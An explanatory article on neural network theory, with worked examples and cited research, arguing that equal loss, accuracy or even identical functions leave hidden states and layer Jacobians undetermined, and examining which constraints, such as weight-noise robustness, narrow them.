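# Why matching a neural network's outputs does not fix its internal computation

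## What is a network's output, and what is its internal computation?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It does this in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. People who build networks mostly judge them by their final outputs. They train, rank and replace networks using scores such as the share of test images labelled correctly. A score computed only from final outputs is an endpoint metric.

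Gu (2026) argues that two networks with the same scores need not work the same way inside, because training on outputs constrains what a network returns for each input but leaves open how it computes the result. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) had already stated in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, that similar outputs can come from dissimilar hidden layers. The strength of the claim depends on what "the same outputs" means and on what one measures inside the networks.

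### Layers, weights and hidden states

The input is a list of numbers, h_0, and the L layers produce the lists h_1, h_2, ..., h_L in turn. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a table of numbers, the weights, and adds another list, the biases. It then applies a simple fixed function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single multiplication and addition. Training sets the weights and biases.

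A hidden state is the list that a layer produces for a given input, and a hidden trajectory is the sequence of hidden states that the input passes through. Here h_L is the output. Gu stops counting one step earlier and treats the final readout as a separate "prediction head". The only difference is one extra layer to keep track of.

Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, give an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, a hidden layer of two units ("neurons"), a and b, and two outputs:

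a = ReLU(−2x_1 + x_2 + 1)  
b = ReLU(x_1 + 2x_2 + 1)  
y_1 = 2a − b + 2  
y_2 = −a − 2b + 2

For the input (0, 1), the hidden state is (2, 3) and the output is (3, −6). If the two outputs are scores for two labels, the network's decision is the first label, since 3 is the larger score. An endpoint metric depends only on the output (3, −6).

Training requires a measure of how bad an output is. For a classifier, the usual method is to convert the scores into probabilities and calculate a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. The penalty is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half and 2.3 when it is one tenth. The loss is the average penalty over the data, and training adjusts the weights in small steps that tend to lower it. Hidden states affect the loss only through the outputs they lead to.

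### What happens to a nudge

A hidden trajectory records where one input goes. To learn what would happen to a slightly different input, one needs derivatives. The layer Jacobian at layer l is the matrix

J_l = ∂h_(l+1)/∂h_l

whose entry in row i and column j gives the rate at which the i-th number of the next hidden state changes as the j-th number of the current one rises. Add a small nudge v to h_l, and h_(l+1) moves by roughly J_l v.

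In the small network, at the input (0, 1), both hidden neurons are active, so J_0 has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, 2). Raising the first input by 0.1 moves the hidden state from (2, 3) to (1.8, 3.1), a change of (−0.2, 0.1). This change has length about 0.22, compared with 0.1 for the input change. Its direction is also different. The input change was in the positive direction of the first coordinate, while the hidden-state change is mostly in the negative direction of the first coordinate, with a smaller positive component in the second.

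At the input (1, 0), the first neuron instead receives −1 and outputs zero, so the top row of J_0 becomes (0, 0). If the input is then perturbed by (0.2, −0.1), the second neuron gains 0.2 from the first input and loses 0.2 from the second, while the first neuron stays at zero. The hidden state remains exactly (0, 2), so no later layer can recover the perturbation. The weights are the same for both inputs but J_0 differs, so a layer Jacobian depends on the input as well as the weights. Gu describes these effects as amplifying, compressing and redirecting a perturbation, and interprets strong amplification as sensitivity and strong compression as loss of information.

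Nudges pass from layer to layer, and the chain rule of calculus gives the total effect. The end-to-end Jacobian, which holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, is the product of the layer Jacobians, with the first layer on the right:

∂h_L/∂h_0 = J_(L−1) ··· J_1 J_0

The second layer of the example has a Jacobian with rows (2, −1) and (−1, −2). Multiplying it by J_0 at the input (0, 1) gives a matrix with rows (−5, 0) and (0, −5). A nudge of 0.1 to the first input should therefore lower the first output by 0.5 and leave the second unchanged, and the output does go from (3, −6) to (2.5, −6). Each layer stretches and turns the nudge, but together they reverse it and multiply it by five. The product does not determine the two matrices, because other pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both equal 12.

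The approximation holds for small nudges, and in a ReLU network it is exact until the nudge switches some neuron on or off. A layer that maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 numbers has a Jacobian with nearly 17 million entries, and a different Jacobian for each input, so experimenters seldom write one out. Gu, for instance, multiplies the Jacobian by sample nudges and measures the results.

### Four grades of endpoint match

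Two networks A and B can have "the same outputs" in at least four senses:

1. Equal loss: their task losses differ by no more than a small tolerance ε, so that |L(A) − L(B)| ≤ ε. This is Gu's definition, and networks that meet it are endpoint-equivalent.
2. Equal decisions: on every input in some test set, both give the highest score to the same label.
3. Close distributions: on the test inputs, the probabilities that A and B assign to the possible labels lie close together by some measure of distance.
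4. Equal functions: A(x) = B(x) for every possible input x, whether or not anyone has tested it. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call this strict equivalence.

Equal loss is a weak form of equivalence because loss is an average, and differences on individual examples can cancel out. Suppose there are two test images and two possible labels. Network A puts probability 0.6 on the right label for both images. Network B puts 0.9 on the right label for one image and 0.4 for the other. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.51 for both networks, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.9 × 0.4, yet A labels both images correctly and B only one. Gu defines equivalence by loss but reports mostly accuracy in the experiments, and neither measure can substitute for the other.

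Two networks with the same accuracy can also give different outputs on many inputs. If two classifiers each label 90% of 1,000 images correctly, each one's 100 errors may fall on the same images as the other's or on entirely different ones. In the second case, they disagree on 200 images and are both right on only 800. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that when two classifiers both have accuracy a, the share of items both get right can be anywhere from max(0, 2a − 1) to a. At 60% accuracy, that range is 20% to 60%. The paper is about quantization, which shrinks a language model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Developers commonly check a quantized model by comparing its accuracy with the original's. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that in compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy, some answers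 had flipped from right to wrong and a similar number from wrong to right.

In real pairs of networks, the errors seem to overlap about halfway. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two standard image classifiers trained on the same data disagree on about as many test images as each gets wrong. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy would then disagree on roughly 100 of 1,000 images. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that when networks differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data, their test error is typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement, so two such classifiers would disagree on 77 to 100 images.

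The amount of disagreement also varies a good deal with the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, a statistical test found only two networks whose accuracy differed detectably from that of the best network in their group. Even so, the share of images on which some members of a group gave conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell networks to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound networks. The 50% figure calls for some caution, partly because fifty networks have more chances to conflict than two do. Accuracy on the breast ultrasounds also varied by as much as 16% within a group without the test detecting a difference, in part because the set of images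 was limited.

If the networks made the same decisions, all of this disagreement would disappear, at least on the test set. But decisions don't show confidence. A network that gives the winning label a probability of 0.51 makes the same decision as one that gives it 0.99. The test set is also only a sample, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may just mean that the inputs were easy, and that differences tend to appear on unfamiliar inputs.

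Closeness of distributions takes confidence into account. The two common measures, for probabilities p and q over the same labels, are

KL divergence = Σ p log(p/q)  
total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

and both are zero when p and q are equal. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give the pair (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.6, 0.15), for which the total variation is 0.1 and the KL divergence about 0.021. Both networks choose the second label.

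Whether a shift of a given size can overturn a decision depends on the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that a decision can change only if the total variation is at least half the margin. The old leader's loss and the new leader's gain must add up to at least the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. In the example, the margin is 0.2, so closing it would take a total variation of at least 0.1; the decision stands because the probability moved towards the leader. With a margin of 0.002, a total variation of 0.001 could produce a tie, and anything more could flip the decision. The list above is therefore not strictly ordered, since networks can have very close distributions and still differ in some decisions, or share every decision while their distributions lie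 far apart.

Felicio also measured how the two are related in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open language models. The share of positions at which the top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Average total variation is therefore useful for estimating how often the top-ranked token changes, but not how much those changes affect performance. On Gemma-3-4B, Felicio compared two ways of pruning (deleting weights). At the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of changed tokens, one lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

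No test set can establish that two networks compute the same function, so Eleftheriadis and colleagues try to prove it instead. They write both networks as logical formulas, add the condition that the outputs differ, and run a solver that searches for values satisfying both the formulas and the condition. If no such values exist, the networks are equal. Otherwise, the solver typically returns an input on which they differ. The method gives certainty, but the researchers found that it does not scale even to the networks people commonly use to read handwritten digits.

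Some of the difficulty of testing whether two networks are equal is inherent in the problem. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves that finding an input on which two ReLU networks choose different top labels is NP-complete, which means that a candidate is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that an algorithm can efficiently decide whether a network with one hidden layer computes a single affine function, meaning one multiplication and one addition. With two hidden layers, the same question is NP-hard. Testing equality must be at least as hard, because a fast equality test would also answer this question. One could work out the affine function from the network's behavior near a single input, then test whether the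 network equals that function everywhere.

We can still deliberately build two networks that give the same output for every input. Swapping the order of the two hidden neurons in the small example, and reordering the weights to match, leaves every output unchanged. This is called a function-preserving change, and we can prove with algebra that the outputs match, without testing them.

The claim that outputs do not fix internal computation is most secure when the networks being compared compute the same function. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, if two networks behave differently, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole discrepancy. Two networks with equal loss may label a tenth of the images differently, in which case different hidden states would be unsurprising. If the networks compute the same function, differences in behaviour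 cannot explain differences in their hidden states. A single pair of networks with the same function but different internal computations also establishes the claim for looser kinds of match, because equal functions have equal losses, equal decisions and identical distributions. Comparisons of separately trained networks, including Gu's, generally match them only on loss or accuracy, so any internal difference they find may come with output differences that the score has averaged out.

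## Why does the training loss leave the hidden layers undetermined?

The training loss depends on a network only through its final outputs, and many different hidden computations produce the same final outputs. All of those computations have the same loss, so we cannot tell from a low loss which one a network performs.

Gu states as a proposition that a small difference in loss does not imply a small difference in hidden states and layer Jacobians, and supports it with experiments but gives no proof. A proof takes only a few lines of algebra and also shows how much the hidden states and Jacobians can differ.

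A loss such as the average penalty on the correct label depends, by definition, on the weights only through the network's outputs. This is no longer true if developers add a penalty on the weights themselves, as they often do. Some losses leave the outputs undetermined as well as the hidden layers. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes weight changes that preserve the whole function from those that preserve only the outputs on certain data, or only the loss. In some training without labels, for example, the loss depends only on how closely pairs of outputs point in the same direction, so rotating all the outputs together changes them without changing the loss.

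### A proof by recoding

Take a network with two layers and, for now, no biases and no nonlinear function. The hidden state is h = W_1x and the output is W_2h. Choose any invertible matrix Q, meaning one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, reverses. Then change both layers:

W_1′ = QW_1  
W_2′ = W_2Q⁻¹

If we replace W_1 with QW_1 and W_2 with W_2Q⁻¹ in a two-layer linear network, where Q is an invertible matrix, the hidden state changes from h to Qh. The output is still W_2Q⁻¹QW_1x = W_2W_1x for every x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) starts from this recoding to describe all the weights with which a linear network can solve a task, a set larger than this recoding alone produces.

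The layer Jacobians change along with the hidden state. J_0 becomes QJ_0, and J_1 becomes J_1Q⁻¹. In a deeper linear network we can recode every hidden layer with its own matrix, which gives

J_l′ = Q_(l+1) J_l Q_l⁻¹

with no recoding at the input or the output. When we multiply the layer Jacobians together, each Q_l meets its own inverse and cancels, so the end-to-end Jacobian stays the same.

Gu's proposition follows if Q multiplies every hidden number by c. The hidden state then moves by |c − 1| times its length and J_0 by |c − 1| times its size, but the loss does not change. Since c can be arbitrarily large, no tolerance on the loss, not even zero, limits how far apart the hidden states can be. This assumes that we measure distance by comparing hidden states number by number, as Gu's experiments do.

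Suppose that in Network 1, W_1 and W_2 are both the identity matrix, so each layer returns its input unchanged. In Network 2, W_1 multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and W_2 multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. For the input (1, 1), the hidden state is (1, 1) in Network 1 and (10, 0.1) in Network 2, but both networks output (1, 1). Network 2's layer Jacobians, diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), multiply to the identity, as do Network 1's.

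The two networks respond differently to noise in their hidden units. Suppose each hidden unit receives independent noise of variance s². In Network 1, the noise reaches the outputs unchanged, so the expected squared error, summed over both outputs, is 2s². In Network 2, the second layer reduces the variance of the noise on the first unit to 0.01s² and increases it on the second to 100s², for a total of 100.01s². The same noise on the inputs gives an error of 2s² in both networks, because it passes through both layers and their product is the same in each network.

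The fifty-fold gap depends on the noise having the same absolute size in every unit. If the noise grew in proportion to each unit's scale, Network 2's first unit would have ten times as much noise as Network 1's first unit, its second unit would have a tenth as much as Network 1's second, and the total would again be 2s².

### When the next layer can cancel the recoding

Any invertible recoding of a hidden layer, linear or not, preserves the network's function if the next layer can undo the recoding and then compute what it did before. In a linear network, this is possible for any recoding by an invertible matrix Q, because the next layer can use W_2Q⁻¹ as its weights instead of W_2. Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, which restricts the recodings that preserve the function.

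Suppose the hidden state is ReLU(W_1x + b_1), and we replace W_1 and b_1 with QW_1 and Qb_1. For the next layer's weights to cancel the change, there must be an invertible matrix B with

ReLU(Qz) = B ReLU(z)

for every z. Multiplying each neuron's number by its own positive factor meets this condition, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) when α is positive. Reordering the neurons also meets it. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, show that for ReLU there is nothing else except combinations of the two. For the sigmoid, a function that squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, only reordering survives.

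Rotating the values before a ReLU can destroy information. Suppose two inputs produce the values (−1, 1) and (−2, 2), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1) and (0, 2). If we first rotate the values a quarter turn counterclockwise, they become (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). The ReLU then turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can tell the two inputs apart.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested this on a five-layer image classifier with an accuracy of about 87%. They recoded one layer just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. Random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. According to their analysis, if a network has shortcuts that add an earlier hidden state to a later one, the layers that a shortcut joins must have the same recoding.

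Large language models have some of the freedom of linear networks. Nearly all of them are transformers, which use a component called attention to determine how much each token draws on the others. An attention head multiplies one token's "query" by another token's "key". These are lists of numbers produced by two weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. As Zhao, Walters and Yu point out, inserting any invertible matrix into the queries and its inverse into the keys therefore leaves every attention score unchanged. The matrices that carry a head's result to the rest of the network have the same freedom.

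### Function-preserving changes in ReLU networks

Braun and colleagues use five kinds of weight change that preserve a ReLU network's outputs, although one preserves them only on the data. The table shows each change applied to Network 1, now with a ReLU on its hidden neurons. Each bracket under "incoming weights" belongs to one hidden neuron, and each bracket under "outgoing weights" to one output.

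| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Hidden state for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Network 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Reordering | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Rescaling (Network 2) | (10, 0), (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0), (0, 10) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 0) |
| Duplicating a neuron | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0) |
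| Adding an idle neuron | (1, 0), (0, 1), (10, 10) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 20) | (1, 0) |
| Using an unused input direction | (4, −3), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0) |

**Reordering** is the most familiar change. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all giving the same function.

**Rescaling** multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Unlike reordering, it gives a continuous range of alternatives. Kutomanov (2026) explains in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* that the output layer is an exception because it has no later layer to undo the change. Doubling every score in a classifier would keep the top label but change the probabilities, and therefore the loss.

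**Duplicating** copies a neuron and divides its outgoing weight, equally or unequally, between the two copies. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives two networks, each with one input and two hidden neurons, that both output 3x for a positive input x and zero for a negative input. For positive x, the neurons contribute x and 2x in one network and 1.5x each in the other. Rescaling doesn't change a neuron's contribution, and reordering only changes which neuron makes which contribution, so neither can turn one network into the other.

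**Idle neurons** have outgoing weights of zero, so their incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's outputs. They can still dominate a comparison of hidden states. Researchers often summarise a layer with a representational similarity matrix, a table of how similar the hidden states are for each pair of inputs. The similarity here is calculated by multiplying two hidden states entry by entry and adding up the results. In Network 1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. With the idle neuron included, their hidden states are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), and their similarity is 100. Each state's similarity to itself is 101, so the two inputs now look nearly identical.

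In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem for networks with one hidden layer. They prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden states only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. On a small task (deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on), they build networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They do not claim that these changes cover every way two networks can compute the same function.

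**Unused input directions** allow weight changes that preserve outputs only on the training data. Suppose that x_1 = x_2 in every training example. The inputs then never vary in the direction (1, −1), so we can add any multiple of (1, −1) to a neuron's incoming weights without changing what it receives. In the table, we add three times that direction to the first neuron's weights, so it now receives 4x_1 − 3x_2. On the training data this still equals x_1, so the hidden states are also unchanged. But J_0 has changed, and for the new input (1, 0) the output is (4, 0) instead of (1, 0). Similarly, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, an image classifier's weights for that pixel can change without affecting its outputs on those images, because they always multiply zero.

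Braun and colleagues measured how much these changes matter under noise. They trained eight networks with 1,024 hidden neurons to read handwritten digits, then altered them by rescaling or duplicating neurons, adding idle ones, or changing weights in unused input directions. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Input noise hurt only the networks with altered weights in unused directions, presumably because it moved inputs in those directions. Weight noise left those networks no worse than the originals, but rescaled networks and those with duplicate or idle neurons deteriorated faster. Of these, the networks with duplicate neurons deteriorated least because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

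When a network has more hidden neurons than data points, more of its weights can change without changing its outputs on that data. For a network with one hidden layer and k data points, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, pick k neurons whose activities on those points form an invertible matrix. All the other neurons can then take any incoming and outgoing weights, because adjusting the outgoing weights of the chosen k restores the outputs on those points exactly. With 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons, 10 outputs and 100 data points, 714,600 of the 794,000 weights are free. Training sets usually have far more examples than a layer has neurons, so the construction more often applies to a small batch than to a whole training set.

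*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) concludes that if a quantity varies under a change to the weights that leaves the network's function exactly the same, it is a property of those particular weights and not of the learned function. The length of a hidden state and the size of a layer Jacobian are such quantities, so we cannot work them out from outputs, however many inputs we try.

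In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed an extreme example from a recurrent network, in which four noisy on-off units feed back into one another, and a chain, in which signals only travel forward. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, both systems give each possible output with exactly the same probability, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

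### Agreement at points and agreement on a region

Matching outputs at the training examples does not fix even the end-to-end derivative. Take a task with one input x, one output, training examples at the whole numbers, and x itself as the correct answer. The curves

y = x  
y = x + 2 sin(πx)

both pass through every training point, so both have zero loss. Yet at x = 0 the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of about 7.3, and at x = 1 the slopes are 1 and about −5.3. Other multiples of the sine give other slopes. A ReLU network cannot draw a sine curve, but with enough neurons it can draw any zigzag with a finite number of corners. If the corners fall between the training points, the line can cross each point at any slope.

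If two networks agree exactly on a whole region around an input, their end-to-end Jacobians are equal wherever they exist in that region, because any small change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount. Their layer Jacobians can still differ, as they do for Networks 1 and 2, which agree on every input.

Two networks that agree along a line can still respond differently to a nudge off it. The network with incoming weights (4, −3) gives the same output as Network 1 wherever x_1 = x_2. For positive inputs on that line, a nudge along the line has the same effect in both networks. A nudge of ε(1, −1), where ε is small, changes the output by ε(1, −1) in Network 1 and by ε(7, −1) in the altered network.

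Two functions can nearly agree across a whole region and still have very different derivatives. The curve y = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of y = x, but its slope at zero is 11 instead of 1. Gu's definition of endpoint-equivalence allows a small difference in loss, so it does not determine the end-to-end derivative, even when the test inputs cover a continuous range.

If two networks agree exactly on one region of inputs, whether they also agree elsewhere depends on the nonlinear function they use. The functions ReLU(x) and x are equal for every positive x and differ for every negative one. But if two networks built from tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, agree on any small region, they agree everywhere, because they compute analytic functions, and an analytic function's values on one small region determine all its other values.

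### From possible networks to trained ones

The argument shows that alternative networks exist, but it does not show whether training finds them. Braun and colleagues altered the weights of a trained digit classifier until its hidden states for 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. No training image's predicted label changed. But the researchers produced the elephants by running an optimiser with that picture as its target, and ordinary training has no such target.

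Two networks with equal loss can also change differently under further training. Suppose Networks 1 and 2 both make the same error e in their first output on the input (1, 1), with a squared-error loss. The training step for the weight from the first hidden unit to that output is proportional to e times the unit's activity, so the step is ten times as large in Network 2, where the unit is ten times as active. If the developers also penalise the sum of the squared weights, the penalty is 4 for Network 1 and about 200 for Network 2.

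Recoding also does not show that two networks differ in more than their coordinates. Dividing Network 2's first hidden number by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 gives Network 1's hidden states. The networks carry the same information in different units, like thermometers marked in Celsius and Fahrenheit. An idle neuron can carry extra information, but no output depends on it. For example, the inputs (−1, 3) and (−2, 3) both give (0, 3) in Network 1, while the idle neuron in the table has an activity of 20 for one and 10 for the other. The recurrent network and the chain that He and colleagues compared do differ in their wiring, but the researchers designed that pair to have matching outputs, so it is not evidence about what training produces.

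## How much can the hidden layers vary, and what narrows the choice?

Recoding a hidden layer produces only some of the networks that solve a task equally well. Braun and colleagues worked out the complete set for two-layer linear networks trained with a squared-error loss. Their formulas separate what the training data determine about the hidden layer from what the data leave free, so we can ask which extra requirements would remove that freedom.

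A linear network is a poor model of a real one, but it still has a hidden layer, and many different pairs of W_1 and W_2 produce the same outputs.

### Four kinds of solution

Braun and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has only three weights. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output:

h = ax_1 + bx_2  
y = ch

Suppose there is a single training example, with input (4, 0) and target 16. The output is 4ac, so the loss is zero whenever ac = 4. The weight b can take any value, because it multiplies zero. The hidden state for the training input is 4a, which can be any number except zero. It is 4 when a = 1 and c = 4, and 400 when a = 100 and c = 0.04.

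A general solution is any setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible training loss. Braun and colleagues pick out three smaller sets, each made up of the general solutions that minimise a particular quantity. In the table, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W, and X is the matrix whose columns are the training inputs, so the columns of W_1X are the hidden states.

| Kind of solution | What it also minimises | Weights in the example | Hidden state for (4, 0) | Do the data fix the similarity matrix? |
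|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | ac = 4, any b | Any number except 0 | No |
| Least-squares | ‖W_2W_1‖² | ac = 4, b = 0 | Any number except 0 | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | ‖W_1X‖² + ‖W_2‖² | a = 1, c = 4, any b | 4 | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² | a = c = 2, b = 0 | 8 | Yes |

In the last two rows, a and c can also both be negative, which flips the sign of the hidden state. The similarity matrix has only one entry here, the square of the hidden state, so the sign doesn't affect it. That entry is 16 for the minimum representation-norm solutions and 64 for the minimum weight-norm ones.

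Every minimum weight-norm solution is also a least-squares solution. The minimum representation-norm solutions only partly overlap with the least-squares ones. For example, the weights a = 1, b = 0, c = 4 belong to both sets, but with b = 5 they are no longer least-squares. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and equally variable), the minimum weight-norm and minimum representation-norm solutions are the same, apart from how the layers divide the overall scale.

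### The formulas

For larger networks, Braun and colleagues distinguish three kinds of directions in which inputs can vary. Relevant directions help predict the target. Irrelevant directions vary in the training data but do not help predict it. Unobserved directions, like x_2 in the example, never appear in the training data.

They then take the best linear map from inputs to targets, with unobserved directions ignored, and write it as USVᵀ. This is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent channels. Each column of V is a relevant input direction, the matching column of U is the pattern it produces in the outputs, and the diagonal matrix S holds the strengths of the channels. As long as the hidden layer has at least as many units as the inputs or the outputs, whichever are fewer, the general solutions are

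W_1 = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ_1P_i + Γ_2P_u  
W_2 = U√S Q⁺ + Ψ + Γ_3(I − HH⁺)

The leading terms perform the task. In the first layer, Vᵀ measures how much of each relevant direction the input contains, √S scales each result by the square root of its channel's strength, and Q spreads the scaled results across the hidden units. In the second layer, Q⁺ undoes Q, √S applies the same scaling again to reach the full strength, and U produces the outputs. Q can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, because that is enough for Q⁺ to undo it.

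The other terms let the hidden layer carry information that the task does not need. P_i and P_u pick out the irrelevant and unobserved parts of the input, and Γ_1 and Γ_2 bring them into the hidden layer. Γ_2 is completely free, but Γ_1 is free only as long as the second layer can cancel any irrelevant information mixed in with the relevant information. Ψ does this cancelling. If the target is x_1, for example, one hidden unit can hold x_1 + x_2 as long as another holds x_2, so that the output can subtract the second from the first. H is the matrix of hidden states for the training data, and Γ_3 sets arbitrary readout weights for hidden directions that those states never use.

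The least-squares solutions add a correction that stops unobserved directions from affecting the output. The correction does not restrict the hidden states on the training data.

The minimum weight-norm solutions are much simpler:

W_1 = R√S Vᵀ  
W_2 = U√S Rᵀ

The Γ terms are gone, and R replaces Q. The columns of R have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so R can rotate or reflect the hidden states but cannot change their lengths or the angles between them. The similarity matrix HᵀH contains R only as RᵀR, which is the identity, so it equals XᵀVSVᵀX and depends only on the training data. In a general solution, QᵀQ takes the place of RᵀR and can vary, so the similarity matrix can vary too.

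The minimum representation-norm solutions also do not fix the rotation or reflection of the hidden representations, or any weights on unobserved inputs. When the training inputs are linearly independent, the hidden representations' similarity matrix is the square root of the targets' similarity matrix, so multiplying it by itself gives the targets' matrix. The hidden similarity matrix then does not depend on how the inputs are encoded.

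### An elephant in the hidden layer

Braun and colleagues used a small task about categories to show how much the hidden layers can vary in the general and least-squares solutions. Each of the 16 items has a random list of 16 numbers as its input. The 31 outputs record the item's place in a hierarchy. For example, a pea is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal or a tree.

The network has 16 hidden units, so its hidden states for the 16 items form a 16-by-16 matrix H. Random inputs like these are linearly independent, so we can choose W_1 to produce any H. If H is invertible, the readout weights W_2 = YH⁻¹, where Y holds the targets, turn it into the correct outputs.

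The researchers chose a table that looks like an elephant when plotted as an image. They calculated first-layer weights that approximately reproduced the table and readout weights that approximately fitted the targets, then ran gradient descent on both layers to reach an exact optimum. The hidden states still looked like an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix had plenty of structure, but none of it reflected the hierarchy.

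The table has 256 entries, which we can choose freely as long as the table is invertible. Rotating and reflecting the hidden states accounts for 120 of these degrees of freedom. The other 136 change the similarity matrix, so most of the freedom affects which items look alike to someone studying the hidden layer.

With minimum representation-norm weights, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden states. With minimum weight-norm weights, the similarity matrix mixes the hierarchy with the random input codes, so the hierarchy is harder to see. In both cases the activities of individual hidden units look arbitrary, because neither constraint fixes the rotation of the hidden layer.

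### Which requirements fix the hidden layer?

Requiring a network to also do well on new data does not reduce its internal freedom, because the error on any dataset depends on the two layers only through their product. Suppose the three-weight network must also produce 3 for the input (0, 1). Then we need both ac = 4 and bc = 3. For any a except zero, we can set c = 4/a and b = 3a/4. The hidden state for the original input is still 4a, so it can be any number except zero. Braun and colleagues prove more generally that, among the optimal solutions to one task, those with the lowest error on a second dataset still include some with almost arbitrary hidden states.

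Robustness to noise in the inputs fails for a similar reason. If we add independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every input number, the expected loss is

training loss + (σ²/2)‖W_2W_1‖²

The noise reaches the output only after passing through both layers, so its effect depends only on their product. All the least-squares solutions minimise this loss. In the example, the extra loss is (σ²/2)(16 + b²c²). Minimising it sets b to zero but does not restrict a.

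Noise in the weights is different because it enters between the layers. If the noise has variance σ_1² in the first layer and σ_2² in the second, the expected loss is

training loss + (1/2P)(σ_1²‖X‖²‖W_2‖² + N_oσ_2²‖W_1X‖²) + a constant

where P is the number of training examples, N_o is the number of outputs, and the constant does not depend on the weights. Noise in the first layer passes through the readout weights, so large readout weights amplify it. Noise in the second layer multiplies the hidden states, so large hidden states amplify it. Making the hidden states smaller means making the readout weights larger, and the loss is lowest when the two effects balance.

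Braun and colleagues choose the variances so that the expression in brackets becomes ‖W_2‖² + ‖W_1X‖², the quantity that defines the minimum representation-norm solutions. For the three-weight network, these variances are 1/16 for the first layer and 1 for the second. Other variances change the overall scale of the hidden states but not the pattern of similarities. The table shows the extra loss for three sets of weights that compute exactly the same function, alongside the extra loss from input noise of variance 1.

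| Weights (b = 0) | Extra loss from input noise | Extra loss from weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, c = 4 | 8 | 16.5 |
| a = 2, c = 2 | 8 | 34.5 |
| a = 10, c = 0.4 | 8 | about 801 |

The researchers also simulated both kinds of noise. They moved a network at random through each set of solutions for 100 steps and averaged the loss over 500,000 random draws at each step. The solutions given by the formulas had the lowest losses.

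Robustness to weight noise therefore fixes the similarity matrix, up to scale, but not the activity of any particular hidden unit. We cannot check for this robustness by running the unaltered network, because all three sets of weights in the table give the same output for every input. Braun and colleagues prove that the similarity matrix is also fixed when both the inputs and the weights are noisy, provided the inputs are whitened. For other inputs, the best solution depends on the input statistics, and they give no explicit formula for it.

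### The same questions in a ReLU network

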